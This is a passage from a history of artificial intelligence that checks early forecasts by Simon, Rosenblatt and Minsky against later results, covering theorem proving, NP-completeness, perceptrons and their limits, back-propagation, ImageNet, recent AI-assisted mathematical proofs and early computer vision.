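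Simon's first forecast came true about 29 years late. Although Deep Blue never held the world chess title, Simon had made an exception for rules that barred machines from competing. He had expected programs to win by searching selectively, as people do, but Deep Blue used a different method.

Selective search eventually succeeded when programs learned which moves to examine. AlphaZero, from Google's DeepMind, started with only the rules of chess. Its neural network looked at each position and estimated who would win and which moves were worth examining. The program played against itself, and after each game it adjusted the network to better predict the moves the search had preferred and the game's result. After nine hours of training and 44 million games on thousands of specialised chips, it played 1,000 games against the chess program Stockfish, winning 155 and losing 6 while examining about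 a thousandth as many positions. The training needed far more computing power than anyone had in 1957.

### The General Problem Solver and resolution

After the Logic Theorist, Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote the General Problem Solver, which was meant to work on more than one subject. *The Research of Allen Newell* (Laird and Rosenbloom, 1992) reports that Newell, as a student, had taken every course offered by the mathematician George Polya, who taught problem solving through heuristics. The program used human methods that included working back from the goal, setting subgoals and means-ends analysis, according to This Could Be Important's *Allen Newell*.

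Means-ends analysis starts from the difference between what one has and what one wants. If a father wants his son to be at nursery school, the difference is distance. A car reduces distance, but his has a flat battery, so getting a new battery becomes a subgoal. The General Problem Solver used this method with a table that listed, for each kind of difference, the actions that might reduce it.

National Academies Press' *Allen Newell* describes the program as the model for work in artificial intelligence for almost a decade. By 1969 the program had solved eleven kinds of problem, most of them small puzzles. For each kind, a person had to describe the objects, list the possible actions and rank the differences. Much of the intelligence needed to solve the problem went into this preparation. In a new area of mathematics, the same preparation would be a large part of the research.

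The method also had trouble when a solution required moving away from the goal. In one well-known puzzle, three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat for two, and cannibals must never outnumber missionaries on either bank. Halfway through, two people have to row back. A program that always tries to get more people across will avoid that step.

Other researchers looked for a single rule that could prove anything provable. In 1965 J. Alan Robinson published resolution, which combines two statements when one contains a claim and the other its opposite:

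From "A or B" and "not-A or C", infer "B or C".

To prove a theorem, the program assumes that the theorem is false and looks for a contradiction. Suppose the program is given two statements, "it is raining" and "either it is not raining or the street is wet". To prove that the street is wet, it adds "the street is not wet". Combining this with the second statement gives "it is not raining", which contradicts the first.

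Given unlimited time and memory, resolution can find a proof of any statement that follows from the axioms in ordinary logic with "all" and "some", but it may run forever on a statement that does not follow. Alonzo Church and Turing had proved in 1936 that no method can always determine whether a statement follows.

In practice, the inferences multiplied too fast. Ten statements form 45 pairs. If every pair gave one new statement, there would be 55 statements after the first round, 1,495 after the second, more than 1.1 million after the third and over 600 billion after the fourth. Only some pairs can be combined, and better versions of resolution cut the number much further. But nearly all the inferences were true and useless, and the program had no way to identify the ones a mathematician would find interesting. More computing power made only another round or so feasible.

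Simon came to recognize these limits. In *Allen Newell* (1997), a National Academy of Sciences memoir of his friend, who had died in 1992, he recalled that after their first programs, Newell turned increasingly to the "limitations and inflexibilities" that kept the programs from becoming a general theory of the mind.

### Easy to check, hard to find

In the 1957 talk, Simon pointed out that the Logic Theorist discovered proofs instead of just verifying them, and that "a simple algorithm could be devised" for verification. In 1971, this difference between finding and checking became the subject of a mathematical theory.

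The theory deals with yes-or-no problems. A problem is in the class P if a computer can solve it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as n^2 or n^3. It is in the class NP if a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. One example of an NP problem is satisfiability, which is deciding whether the letters in a list of conditions such as "A or not-B or C" can each be made true or false so that every condition is met. Checking one proposal is easy, but 100 letters have 2^100 combinations, and a Rubin chip trying one per operation would take about 300 million years to try them all.

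In *The Complexity of Theorem-Proving Procedures* (1971), Stephen Cook proved that a computer can quickly translate any problem in NP into a satisfiability problem. The next year Richard Karp showed that the same was true of 21 problems, including versions of scheduling, packing and route finding. These problems are called NP-complete, and a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP, including deciding whether a theorem has a proof of at most a given length.

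Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists believe none exists. If they are right, no program can solve every large case of these problems both exactly and quickly. This explained why so many early programs worked on small examples and failed on large ones.

NP-completeness does not prove that artificial intelligence is impossible. Nobody has proved that P and NP differ, and even if they do, the result concerns the hardest cases, which may be rare in practice. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026) gives the example of the shortest round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden, an instance of an NP-complete problem. Keld Helsgaun found a route in March 2003. By June, researchers had shown that no other route could be more than 69 units shorter, out of 855,597, a margin small enough for most travellers. Proving that his route was the shortest took them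 until May 2004 and the equivalent of 85 years on one computer.

People do not solve the hardest cases of NP-complete problems exactly either. An intelligent machine would need good answers to the problems that come up in practice, and NP-completeness does not rule out finding them.

In October 2026 the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic announced faster methods for satisfiability with three letters in each condition. If correct, they refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption that the time for this problem must grow exponentially. OpenAI's method takes less than exponential time but more than any fixed power of the problem's size, so it does not settle whether P equals NP, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. A computer had checked OpenAI's proof, and two of the researchers who proposed the hypothesis agreed to examine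 it. They had not given a verdict by 7 November, according to *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026).

### An important new theorem

The best result by Simon's deadline was new but hardly important. In 1966 a program called SAM, working with human guidance, proved a statement that settled an open question about lattices, a kind of algebraic structure.

In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved the first famous theorem with a computer's help. It states that four colours are enough for any flat map on which neighbouring countries must differ in colour. Mathematicians had been trying to prove this since 1852. Appel and Haken reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 cases, which computers spent more than 1,000 hours checking. The theorem was important, but people discovered the proof, using computers for the calculations.

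The Robbins problem fits the word "discover" better. In 1933 Herbert Robbins asked whether three particular equations were enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". William McCune of Argonne National Laboratory gave the question to his program EQP in 1996, and after eight days it found a proof that they were, without being told which steps to take. If a specialised question counts as important, Simon's second forecast came true about 29 years late, like his first.

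Language models offered a different way to prove theorems. They learn from mathematical writing which steps are likely to help, much as AlphaZero learned which chess moves were worth considering. They also make mistakes, so researchers often have them write proofs in Lean, a language in which a small, reliable program can check every step.

Early claims needed a lot of checking. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, whose website listed the problems, replied that "open" on the site meant only that he did not know of a solution. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had found existing papers.

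A result OpenAI published in May 2026 held up better. Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and most mathematicians believed that arrangements based on a square grid were essentially the best. An OpenAI model found an infinite family of arrangements that have more such pairs than the grid, by a factor that grows as a power of n. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it.

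Some later results were less original than they first seemed. Scientific American reports that another OpenAI model, Astra, produced a proof about infinite groups whose key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. This is a fair correction to the publicity, but mathematicians also build proofs from other people's ideas. A researcher who co-wrote the 2019 paper called Astra's result creative.

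OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, announced a proof that the equations of fluid motion can break down in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each for solving seven problems, including this one. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his colleagues then found that the Lean proof did not match the written one. Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that two mathematicians who had been working on the problem accused OpenAI of using their data and ideas, which the company denies.

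On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts at once, after giving a model about 4,000 problems. The average result took as much computing as three hours of OpenAI's best public service, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Many came with Lean proofs, but outsiders had not checked most of them. OpenAI withdrew three the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports.

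One of the 722 dealt with the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. OpenAI's model produced a claimed proof that no zero has a real part above 7/8. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich, quoted in Roberts's *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*, says that a person who proved this would get "an instant Fields Medal", the highest honour for mathematicians under 40.

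Six weeks later, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of a much stronger result, the Riemann hypothesis. This hypothesis, from 1859, is that every zero has a real part of exactly 1/2, apart from some well-understood ones at negative even numbers. Alpöge found the proof with the company's model Claude, and it was 17 million lines of Lean. If the proof is right, OpenAI's statement about 7/8 is also true, whether or not OpenAI's own proof is sound.

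*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by outside volunteers from the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified this proof the next day. Lean can confirm only that a proof establishes the statement in the file, so the volunteers used two separate tools to check that this statement matched the hypothesis as number theorists had already written it in Lean's main library. They also ran several independent checkers on the proof. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo did his own check of all 175,187 files and found no errors. But his 265-page guide for human readers, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), still rests on thirteen hypotheses that he has not proved there.

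According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can*, Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work, while Claude supplied key steps that he says he does not yet fully understand. The unit-distance result fits Simon's wording more closely, because the model found it and people only checked it. On a strict reading, Simon's second forecast came true in May 2026, more than 58 years late. If only a famous theorem counts, it came true with the Riemann hypothesis result, 59 years and six days after the deadline.

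### Music and psychology

Simon based the forecast about music on the ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois, which Lejaren Hiller and Leonard Isaacson had programmed to compose a string quartet, the *Illiac Suite*. The program chose notes at random and rejected those that broke the rules of counterpoint. Following these rules did not ensure that the music was worth hearing. Simon had heard from "a competent judge" that the quartet was aesthetically interesting, but by 1967 critics still valued computer music mainly as an experiment.

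David Cope's program EMI did better by recombining patterns from a composer's works. At the University of Oregon in 1997, an audience heard three pieces, one by Bach, one by EMI in his style and one by a living composer, Steve Larson. Most listeners thought EMI's piece was the Bach and Larson's was the computer's. The listeners were not critics, however, and EMI was imitating a style that a person had invented. Whether a computer has met Simon's standard is still partly a matter of taste, but a reasonable date for meeting it would be the 1990s or later.

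The forecast about psychology is the only one of the four that remains clearly unfulfilled. Newell and Simon did a great deal to bring it about, and their book *Human Problem Solving* (1972) was very influential. Programs became an accepted kind of psychological theory, but never the usual kind. *Invisible Hands and Fine Calipers* (Robinaugh, Haslbeck and colleagues, 2021) still urged psychologists to use formal theories, and noted a growing view that theory in the field was in crisis. The obstacle was only partly technical. A program has to specify every step of a mental process, and nobody knows enough to do that for most of what psychologists study.

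Simon and Newell continued to defend the ideas behind their forecasts. In 1971 they reprinted passages from their 1958 account of human problem solving, with a few words changed, as still accurate. In their Turing Award lecture, Newell and Simon (1976) argued that a system that manipulates symbols has everything needed for general intelligence, and that the task of intelligence is to keep search from growing unmanageably large. AlphaZero supports the second claim, since it won by searching less. It is harder to reconcile with the first, because a neural network guided its search, and nobody had written that network's numbers as symbols or rules.

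## The perceptron and the claims made for it in 1958

Simon and Newell wrote their programs' rules themselves, but Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, wanted a machine that would learn from examples, as a model of how the brain might do it. He called his design the perceptron. The Office of Naval Research began funding the work in July 1957, and the Navy showed it to reporters in Washington on 7 July 1958.

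Nobody had built a perceptron yet, so Rosenblatt simulated one on the Weather Bureau's IBM 704. The computer read cards with squares marked on the left or the right, and after about fifty trials it could tell them apart. The next day the New York Times printed an agency report headed "New Navy Device Learns by Doing". According to its opening sentence, the Navy expected the computer to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence".

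### The Navy's words, the reporter's and Rosenblatt's

That list is the reporter's summary, not a quotation. The report does quote the Navy calling the perceptron the first non-living mechanism that could recognise its surroundings "without any human training or control". These words were probably Rosenblatt's, since he made the same claim in almost the same sentence in *The Design of an Intelligent Automaton*, an article for his laboratory's magazine that summer (Rosenblatt, 1958).

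The claims about self-reproduction and consciousness come from the reporter's paraphrase of Rosenblatt, who reportedly said that people could, in principle, build brains that would reproduce themselves on an assembly line and be conscious of their existence. Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond* prints this as a direct quotation and omits "in principle", which makes a remark about what is possible sound more like a promise. Rosenblatt's article does not mention walking, self-reproduction or consciousness.

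Rosenblatt wrote in the article that a perceptron could in principle read print and handwriting and respond to spoken commands. He suggested that later machines might translate speech, prepare abstracts for libraries, land aircraft, and travel on spacecraft to describe other planets. But he called this speculation and told readers not to expect practical applications in the immediate future. He wrote that the next stage might take two years or ten.

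Rosenblatt complained in *Principles of Neurodynamics* (1961) that the press had behaved like "a pack of happy bloodhounds", and cited an Oklahoma headline about a Frankenstein monster. He insisted that the perceptron was first of all a brain model. His complaint about the monster was fair, but some of the exaggeration was his own. Marshall Yovits, who was responsible for the Navy's funding, said in an interview for Olazaran (1991), *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, that the sponsors had welcomed the publicity because a government agency needs public support. Life magazine was still telling readers in 1961 that the perceptron "teaches itself generalizations", in an article that *The machines are taking over* reprints in part.

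Rosenblatt's most important claim in 1958 was that a perceptron could learn without a teacher. He reported a new proof that a perceptron whose connection strengths decayed over time would sort any environment into meaningful classes by itself. Three years later he wrote that perceptrons of this simple kind did not reach useful states without a trainer, except under unusual conditions. By then he was making the claim about more complicated networks instead.

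### How a perceptron decides and learns

The first perceptron built as a machine, the Mark I, was working by 1960. It had a grid of 20 by 20 photocells, 512 association units and eight response units. Fixed wires connected photocells to association units more or less at random. An association unit switched on if its photocells sent it a strong enough signal. Training changed only the connections from the association units to the response units, which motors adjusted by turning dials.

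A response unit multiplies each incoming signal x by a number called a weight, w, and adds up the results. It also adds a fixed amount b, which sets the threshold, and answers 1 if

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b ≥ 0

and 0 if not. The learning rule changes the weights only after a mistake. If the answer should have been 1, it adds 1 to b and to the weight of every input that was on. If the answer should have been 0, it subtracts 1 from each of them.

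Suppose a unit has weights of 1, −2 and 0, with b = 0, and a picture of the letter A turns on the first two inputs. The sum is 1 − 2 = −1, so the unit outputs 0, though the trainer wanted 1 for an A. The rule changes the weights to 2, −1 and 0, and b to 1. The sum for the same picture is now 2 − 1 + 1 = 2, so the unit correctly outputs 1. The change may make the output wrong for another picture that shares these inputs, so the trainer has to go through the examples repeatedly.

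Rosenblatt's convergence theorem guarantees that the corrections to the weights will eventually stop, provided that some setting of the weights gets every example right and that every example keeps coming back. The first condition means that a flat boundary must separate the two classes. With two inputs, each example is a point on a sheet of paper, and the weights define a straight line with the answer 1 on one side and 0 on the other. With three inputs the boundary is a plane, and with more it is the equivalent of a plane in a higher dimension.

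Rosenblatt acknowledged that his original proof was not rigorous, and several mathematicians improved it. A short version that Albert Novikoff published in 1962 also limits the number of corrections. Think of the weights, including b, as an arrow that starts with length zero. Suppose that no example is further than R from the origin and that the separating plane leaves a gap of at least g on either side. Each correction moves the arrow at least g in the right direction, so after k corrections it is at least kg long. But the rule corrects the arrow only when it points the wrong way for an example, and such a correction adds at most R² to the square of its length. The arrow is therefore at most R√k long, which gives

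kg ≤ R√k, and so k ≤ (R/g)²

With R = 10 and g = 0.5, the rule makes at most 400 corrections.

The theorem covers only the training examples, not new ones. Rosenblatt also proved that a perceptron could learn any classification of pictures if it had one association unit for every possible picture. He called this solution uneconomical. For a grid of 400 cells that are either on or off, it would require 2⁴⁰⁰ units, or about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰, which is roughly Shannon's estimate of the number of possible chess games.

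A real machine had far fewer association units. A theorem by Rosenblatt's colleagues R. D. Joseph and Louise Hay implies that with 512 association units and 1,024 pictures, at most half of all the ways to divide the pictures into two classes have a solution. With 2,000 pictures, practically none do. This measure is pessimistic because the classes that interest people are not random, but the Mark I did run out of capacity quickly. It learned the 26 letters in a fixed position, which Rosenblatt considered about its limit. With two typefaces it got no more than about 85 per cent right, and moving a letter was likely to make it fail on a task this hard.

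Rosenblatt himself described faults in the perceptron. A perceptron that had learned to tell circles from triangles in the upper half of its field of view could not do so in the lower half. It also could not break a problem into parts. To add a million digits, it would need to represent all 10^(1,000,000) possible sequences, whereas a machine that added one digit at a time would need only about 10⁸ states. He thought existing designs might be good enough for reading machines and recognising clearly separated words, but hardly for pictures.

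### What a single unit cannot compute

The simplest task beyond a single unit is exclusive-or. The unit has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and must answer 1 if exactly one of them is on. *Limitations & Breakthroughs*, a set of teaching notes, writes out what this requires of the weights:

| Inputs | Required answer | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | b < 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | w₂ + b ≥ 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | w₁ + b ≥ 0 |
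| 1 and 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ + b < 0 |

Adding the two conditions for the answer 1 gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≥ 0. Subtracting b from both sides gives w₁ + w₂ + b ≥ −b. Since b is negative, −b is positive, so w₁ + w₂ + b must be greater than zero. But the last row of the table requires it to be less than zero. No weights can satisfy all four conditions, so training cannot find any.

The four cases can be plotted as the corners of a square, with the 1s at two opposite corners. No straight line separates those two corners from the other two.

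Rosenblatt knew about this limit years before 1969, when popular histories often say it took him by surprise. In his 1961 book, he left it to the reader to check that a unit connected directly to the photocells could not learn every classification. This was one of his reasons for putting association units in between. If one association unit happens to respond only when both inputs are on, the response unit can give it a large negative weight and compute exclusive-or.

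### Parity, connectedness and the 1969 book

*Perceptrons* (1969), by Minsky and Seymour Papert, a mathematician who had joined him at MIT, deals with perceptrons that do have this middle layer. They thought that good theories seldom develop without well-understood special cases, so they studied a few problems very thoroughly. They let an association unit compute anything from the part of the picture it saw, but limited that part to either a certain number of dots or a small patch. A single response unit added up the results, and the learning took place there.

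Parity is the problem of deciding whether the number of black dots in a picture is odd. With two dots, it is the same as exclusive-or. Suppose a perceptron can do this for a picture of n dots, with each of its units taking input from at most k of them. Parity does not depend on which dots are black, so averaging the weights over all rearrangements of the dots gives another perceptron that works. Its weighted sum depends only on m, the number of black dots, and is a polynomial in m of degree at most k. This polynomial must be negative when m is even and positive when m is odd, so it changes sign n times as m goes from 0 to n, and its degree must be at least n. At least one unit must therefore take input from every dot.

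Minsky and Papert also showed how large the weights become. If each unit checks whether all the dots in its group are black, and the weights are whole numbers, the weight for a group of s dots must be at least 2^(s−1). For the Mark I's 400 photocells, the largest weight would be at least 2³⁹⁹, about 10¹²⁰, and the perceptron would need a unit for every possible group of dots.

A perceptron can compute parity easily if every unit is connected to the whole picture. For 400 dots, 400 units are enough: one that responds when at least one dot is black, one that responds when at least two are, and so on. The response unit gives them weights of +1 and −1 alternately, so the total is 1 for an odd number of black dots and 0 for an even number. The limit is therefore on combining partial views, which people had hoped perceptrons would be good at.

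Connectedness is the question of whether a figure is all in one piece. Take three long parallel lines, one above the other. At each end, a short stroke joins the middle line to either the top line or the bottom one. If one stroke goes up and the other goes down, all three lines are connected. If both go the same way, one line is left over. Now suppose that each unit sees only a small patch, so none can see both ends. Call the total contribution of the units at the left end L₁ if the stroke goes up and L₂ if it goes down, and similarly R₁ and R₂ at the right end. All the other units, together with b, contribute a constant M. For the perceptron to answer 1 when the figure is connected, it needs:

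- L₁ + R₂ + M ≥ 0 and L₂ + R₁ + M ≥ 0 (connected)
- L₁ + R₁ + M < 0 and L₂ + R₂ + M < 0 (not connected)

The two sums on the first line add up to L₁ + L₂ + R₁ + R₂ + 2M, and so do the two on the second. This total cannot be both negative and not negative, so no such perceptron exists. Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron also fails on large enough pictures if each unit looks at a fixed number of dots, even when those dots can be anywhere in the picture. An ordinary computer program can settle the question by following the lines one dot at a time, using very little memory.

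These theorems are correct, but they apply to perceptrons with one layer of adjustable weights. *Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, from the same teaching notes, lists what people took them to mean, including that neural networks in general could not compute exclusive-or and were useless for vision.

### Training more than one layer

A network with another layer can escape these limits if its middle units compute the right things. The difficulty was training those units, because the trainer knows the correct output for a response unit but not for a middle unit. Rosenblatt stated this problem clearly in 1961 and tried to solve it with what he called a "back-propagating error correction procedure".

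His procedure relied on chance. If a middle unit was contributing to a mistake, the procedure tried to switch it off, with a probability of perhaps 0.9. If an inactive unit could have helped, the procedure tried to switch it on. Rosenblatt proved that, with bounded weights on the response side, this would eventually find a solution if one existed, though it might take a very long time. His colleague Carl Kesler tested the procedure on perceptrons with 20 or 50 middle units that had to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. It often helped, but learning became worse if the middle layer changed too quickly. At the end of the book, Rosenblatt still listed an efficient training method for these connections as an unsolved problem.

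Part of the difficulty was the threshold. A unit that jumps from 0 to 1 usually gives the same answer after a tiny change in a weight, so the trainer cannot tell whether the change was in the right direction. Back-propagation in the modern sense replaces the jump with a smooth curve, such as

s(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

which rises gradually from 0 to 1. Every small change in a weight then changes the error slightly, and calculus shows by how much.

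The smallest example is a chain of two units. The input x produces the middle signal h = s(wx), and this produces the output y = s(vh). If t is the right answer, let the error be (y − t)² ÷ 2. The rate at which the error changes is:

- for the output weight v: (y − t) × y(1 − y) × h
- for the middle weight w: (y − t) × y(1 − y) × v × h(1 − h) × x

The part (y − t) × y(1 − y) is the same in both. The computer calculates it once at the output and passes it back through v to the earlier layer, which gives the method its name. For example, if x = 1, w = 0, v = 2 and t = 0, then h = 0.5, y is about 0.73, and the rate for w is about 0.07. Lowering w by 0.1 will reduce the error by about 0.007. The program makes a small change of this kind to every weight, then repeats the process with the next example.

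A single pass backwards through the network gives the rate at which the error changes with each weight, and takes about twice as much work as calculating the output. Testing the weights one at a time would take a separate run of the network for each. The Finnish mathematician Seppo Linnainmaa described the general calculation in 1970, and Paul Werbos proposed it for neural networks in his 1974 Harvard thesis. It became widely known only in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that middle units trained this way came to represent useful features of the training examples.

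Back-propagation has no equivalent of the convergence theorem. It can settle on weights that are better than any nearby ones but still bad. In practice this was much less of a problem than people had feared, especially in large networks.

### A million photographs

Back-propagation could train the layers that neural networks needed, but there was still too little data and computing power. In 1989 Yann LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Laboratories trained a network to read handwritten digits from American postal codes. Training on 7,291 images took three days on a workstation, and the network misread about 5 per cent of new images. The result was useful, but the task involved only small images and ten possible labels.

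Classifying photographs required far more examples. Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* describes a film from the mid-1960s in which a researcher teaches a perceptron to tell men from women. He projects one slide at a time and presses a switch marked "right" or "wrong". The machine misclassifies George Harrison of the Beatles as a woman because of his hair. Collecting a million such examples was impractical before the internet. In 2009, Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues published ImageNet, a collection of photographs from the web that they had paid thousands of people to label.

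From 2010, an annual contest used about 1.2 million of these photographs in 1,000 categories. A program could name five categories for each new photograph, and it made an error if none was right. The 2011 winner used features that people had designed and had an error rate of 25.8 per cent. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, of the University of Toronto, entered a neural network with eight layers of adjustable weights. Its error rate was 15.3 per cent, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. Most researchers in computer vision switched to neural networks within a few years. By 2015 the best error rate was 3.6 per cent, below the 5.1 per cent measured for a person who had practised the task.

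The Toronto network had 60 million weights, and its training took five or six days on two graphics cards made for computer games. If the cards ran at full speed, an IBM 704 would have needed more than a million years for the same work. The photographs, reduced to 256 by 256 pixels in colour, would have filled about 58,000 of its tapes. Building the network in special-purpose hardware would not have helped much in 1961. Rosenblatt called the Mark I's motors and hand-wired connections "intolerable" for very large machines.

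In 1958 Rosenblatt expected machines to read handwriting, obey spoken commands and translate speech, and neural networks now do all three routinely. He gave no dates for these predictions, so they cannot be counted as late. The claim about learning without human training has proved less accurate, since the Toronto network depended on more than a million human labels. Language models come closer to it, because they learn most of what they know from unlabelled text.

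### Whether the book ended the research

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig write, in a textbook quoted by Muehlhauser, that as a result of *Perceptrons*, money for neural-network research "soon dwindled to almost nothing". Minsky and Papert hoped to discourage this research. They wrote of a "therapeutic compulsion" to dispel a misconception, and Papert later admitted "some hostility" behind the work, partly because they thought funding was going to waste. Charles Rosen, who led a neural-network group at the Stanford Research Institute, suspected that Minsky resented Rosenblatt's fame in a field Minsky had tried and given up. This is a rival's guess, but Minsky had worked on neural networks early in his career.

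There is also good evidence that the decline began before 1969. Minsky told Olazaran that people were getting worried by 1965, because researchers wanted money for bigger machines but "didn't seem to be going anywhere". Minsky was hardly neutral, but Rosenblatt's own list of faults supports him. Rosen's group had already turned to building a robot with symbolic methods. According to *The Perceptron's Fall*, Marvin Denicoff of the Office of Naval Research recalled that ARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, gave symbolic AI far more money than the Navy gave Rosenblatt.

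The dates do not entirely rule out the book as a cause of the field's decline, because Minsky and Papert had published some of its results in 1967, and Minsky had been arguing with Rosenblatt at conferences since the late 1950s. *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996) presents the dispute as less about the theorems than about how people interpreted them. It argues that the official conclusion, that researchers had to abandon neural networks, became established because symbolic AI was gaining money and authority and needed to justify its position. This fits the evidence better than the idea that one book ended the field. The theorems did not rule out networks with several trained layers, but nobody could train such networks, and a sponsor who read the book in 1969 had no successful example to weigh against it. Rosenblatt died in a boating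 accident in 1971. Later that decade a physics student, David Tank, saw one of his laboratory's machines sitting unused in a barn.

Minsky and Papert wrote of their "intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile", referring to networks with more layers. O'Toole (2026), in *(Multilayer Perceptrons) Our Intuitive Judgment That the Extension Is Sterile*, traces the phrase to their 1969 book and calls it the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology. This is too harsh, because in the same sentence they called confirming or rejecting that judgment an important research problem. Papert (1988) retold the standard history of the dispute as a fairy tale. In that version, the book had demonstrated "much less" than the death of neural networks, and had misled readers by treating one-layer perceptrons as central to the subject.

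Minsky and Papert's judgment about further layers in *Perceptrons* (1969) was a forecast, and it failed. Their best defence is that they were looking for a theory as clean as the convergence theorem, and nobody has found one for networks with several layers. Parity has also remained hard to learn by back-propagation. But when they reissued the book in 1988, two years after back-propagation became well known, they wrote that little of significance had changed since 1969. They also doubted that the new method would work on much larger problems. That doubt was reasonable given the small experiments of the time, but the ImageNet contest of 2012 showed that it was wrong.

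## Machines that see and move

Minsky expected an ordinary computer with the right program to handle pictures, though he did not think perceptrons would get far with them. In a 1961 panel discussion reprinted by Muehlhauser, Shannon suggested that pattern recognition might need a different kind of computer. Minsky, who was on the same panel, bet that an IBM 704, "if properly programmed, could read printed letters faster than a human", and that it would eventually read handwriting faster too. He gave no date, and John Pierce, who later chaired the ALPAC committee, replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?"

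### Reading print and handwriting

The prediction about print was sound. Minsky explains in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961) that all the printed copies of a letter come from the same piece of type. A program can correct a letter's size and position, compare it with a stored template for each letter, and choose the best match.

A person who reads 250 words a minute reads about 25 characters a second. At that speed, the 704 could run about 1,600 instructions per character. A letter drawn on a grid of 20 by 20 dots fills 12 words of the machine's memory, so matching it against 70 templates means comparing 840 words with fewer than two instructions for each, which is too few. But the program could test single dots instead, a method that Minsky reports worked surprisingly well on letters already corrected for size and position. If each test halves the number of candidates, seven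 tests can pick out one character in 70, since 2^7 = 128. Those tests take a few dozen instructions, leaving the rest for making corrections and handling smudges. Nobody seems to have settled the bet on a 704, but by 1976 Ray Kurzweil's company had a machine that read ordinary printed books aloud to blind people.

Handwritten letters vary in shape because they aren't printed from type. Eisenberg's *A Jangling Noise of Words*, from the Harper's magazine archive, describes how Selfridge's letter-reading program, Pandemonium, failed when someone altered the shapes of the letters in "Rat". Minsky recalled in an interview for Web of Stories that hand-printed text "wasn't so hard" but that handwriting was harder, unless the machine could record the pen's motion.

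The network that LeCun's group trained on postal codes in 1989 had about 65,000 connections. Each connection needs at least three instructions (fetch, multiply and add), so an IBM 704 would have taken about five seconds per digit, over a hundred times too slow to beat a person. Minsky probably lost the second bet, though someone might still find a method that needs far less computation.

### The summer of 1966

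*The Summer Vision Project* (Papert, 1966), a memo dated 7 July, describes a plan to use MIT's summer workers to build "a significant part of a visual system". The first goal was to divide a camera picture into likely objects, likely background and "chaos". The second was to describe the shape and surface of each region, and the last was to name each object by comparing it with a stored list of familiar ones.

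In July the programs were to handle non-overlapping balls, bricks and cylinders with plain faces against a plain background. In August they were to handle objects with more complicated surfaces, such as a cigarette pack with writing on it, and then tools and cups.

The memo assigns tasks to eleven people, with Gerald Sussman as coordinator. A popular story describes a smaller project, in which Minsky told one undergraduate, usually named as Sussman, to spend the summer connecting a camera to a computer and getting it to describe what it saw. Minsky may have said something like this to a student. Papert wanted a working system for a short list of objects, which would be "a real landmark" in the field. *The summer vision project* (Jayatilaka, 2023) exaggerates this goal by calling the memo a plan to solve most open problems in computer vision in one summer.

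Even so, the schedule was far too optimistic. Leslie Lamport, one of the eleven and later a leading computer scientist, says in *Summer Vision Programs* that the document describing his programs is of no technical interest. The project's goal for July 1966 was to handle balls and cylinders. Seven years after the project, Minsky and Papert (1973) were still asking for money to work on drawings with curved lines, according to the contents list of their *Proposal to ARPA for Continued Research on A.I. for 1973*.

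### From brightness to blocks

Seeing takes people no noticeable effort, so it is easy to assume that a camera does most of the work. But a camera only supplies a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each dot, and very different scenes can produce the same numbers. Brightness depends on both the light falling on a surface and the fraction it reflects. If grey card reflects 40 per cent of the light and white card reflects 80 per cent, grey card under 100 units of light looks the same as white card under 50:

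100 × 0.4 = 50 × 0.8 = 40

Size and distance are ambiguous in the same way. A block 10 centimetres wide at one metre looks as wide in the picture as a block 20 centimetres wide at two metres. A program needs assumptions about the world to choose between them.

Most early programs assumed a world of blocks. Brooks recalls in *Bothersome Bystanders and Self Driving Cars* and other essays on the same site that researchers in the early 1960s had to photograph a scene on film, mount the print on a rotating drum and measure its brightness one point at a time. In 1963, Larry Roberts of MIT showed that a program could recover all the edges of wooden blocks from such a picture if someone lit the scene carefully.

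A simple edge finder looks for jumps in brightness. Suppose one row of the picture reads:

50, 51, 50, 52, 90, 91, 90

The differences between neighbours are 1, −1, 2, 38, 1 and −1. Only the 38 exceeds a threshold of, say, 10, so the program marks an edge there. It then joins neighbouring marks into lines.

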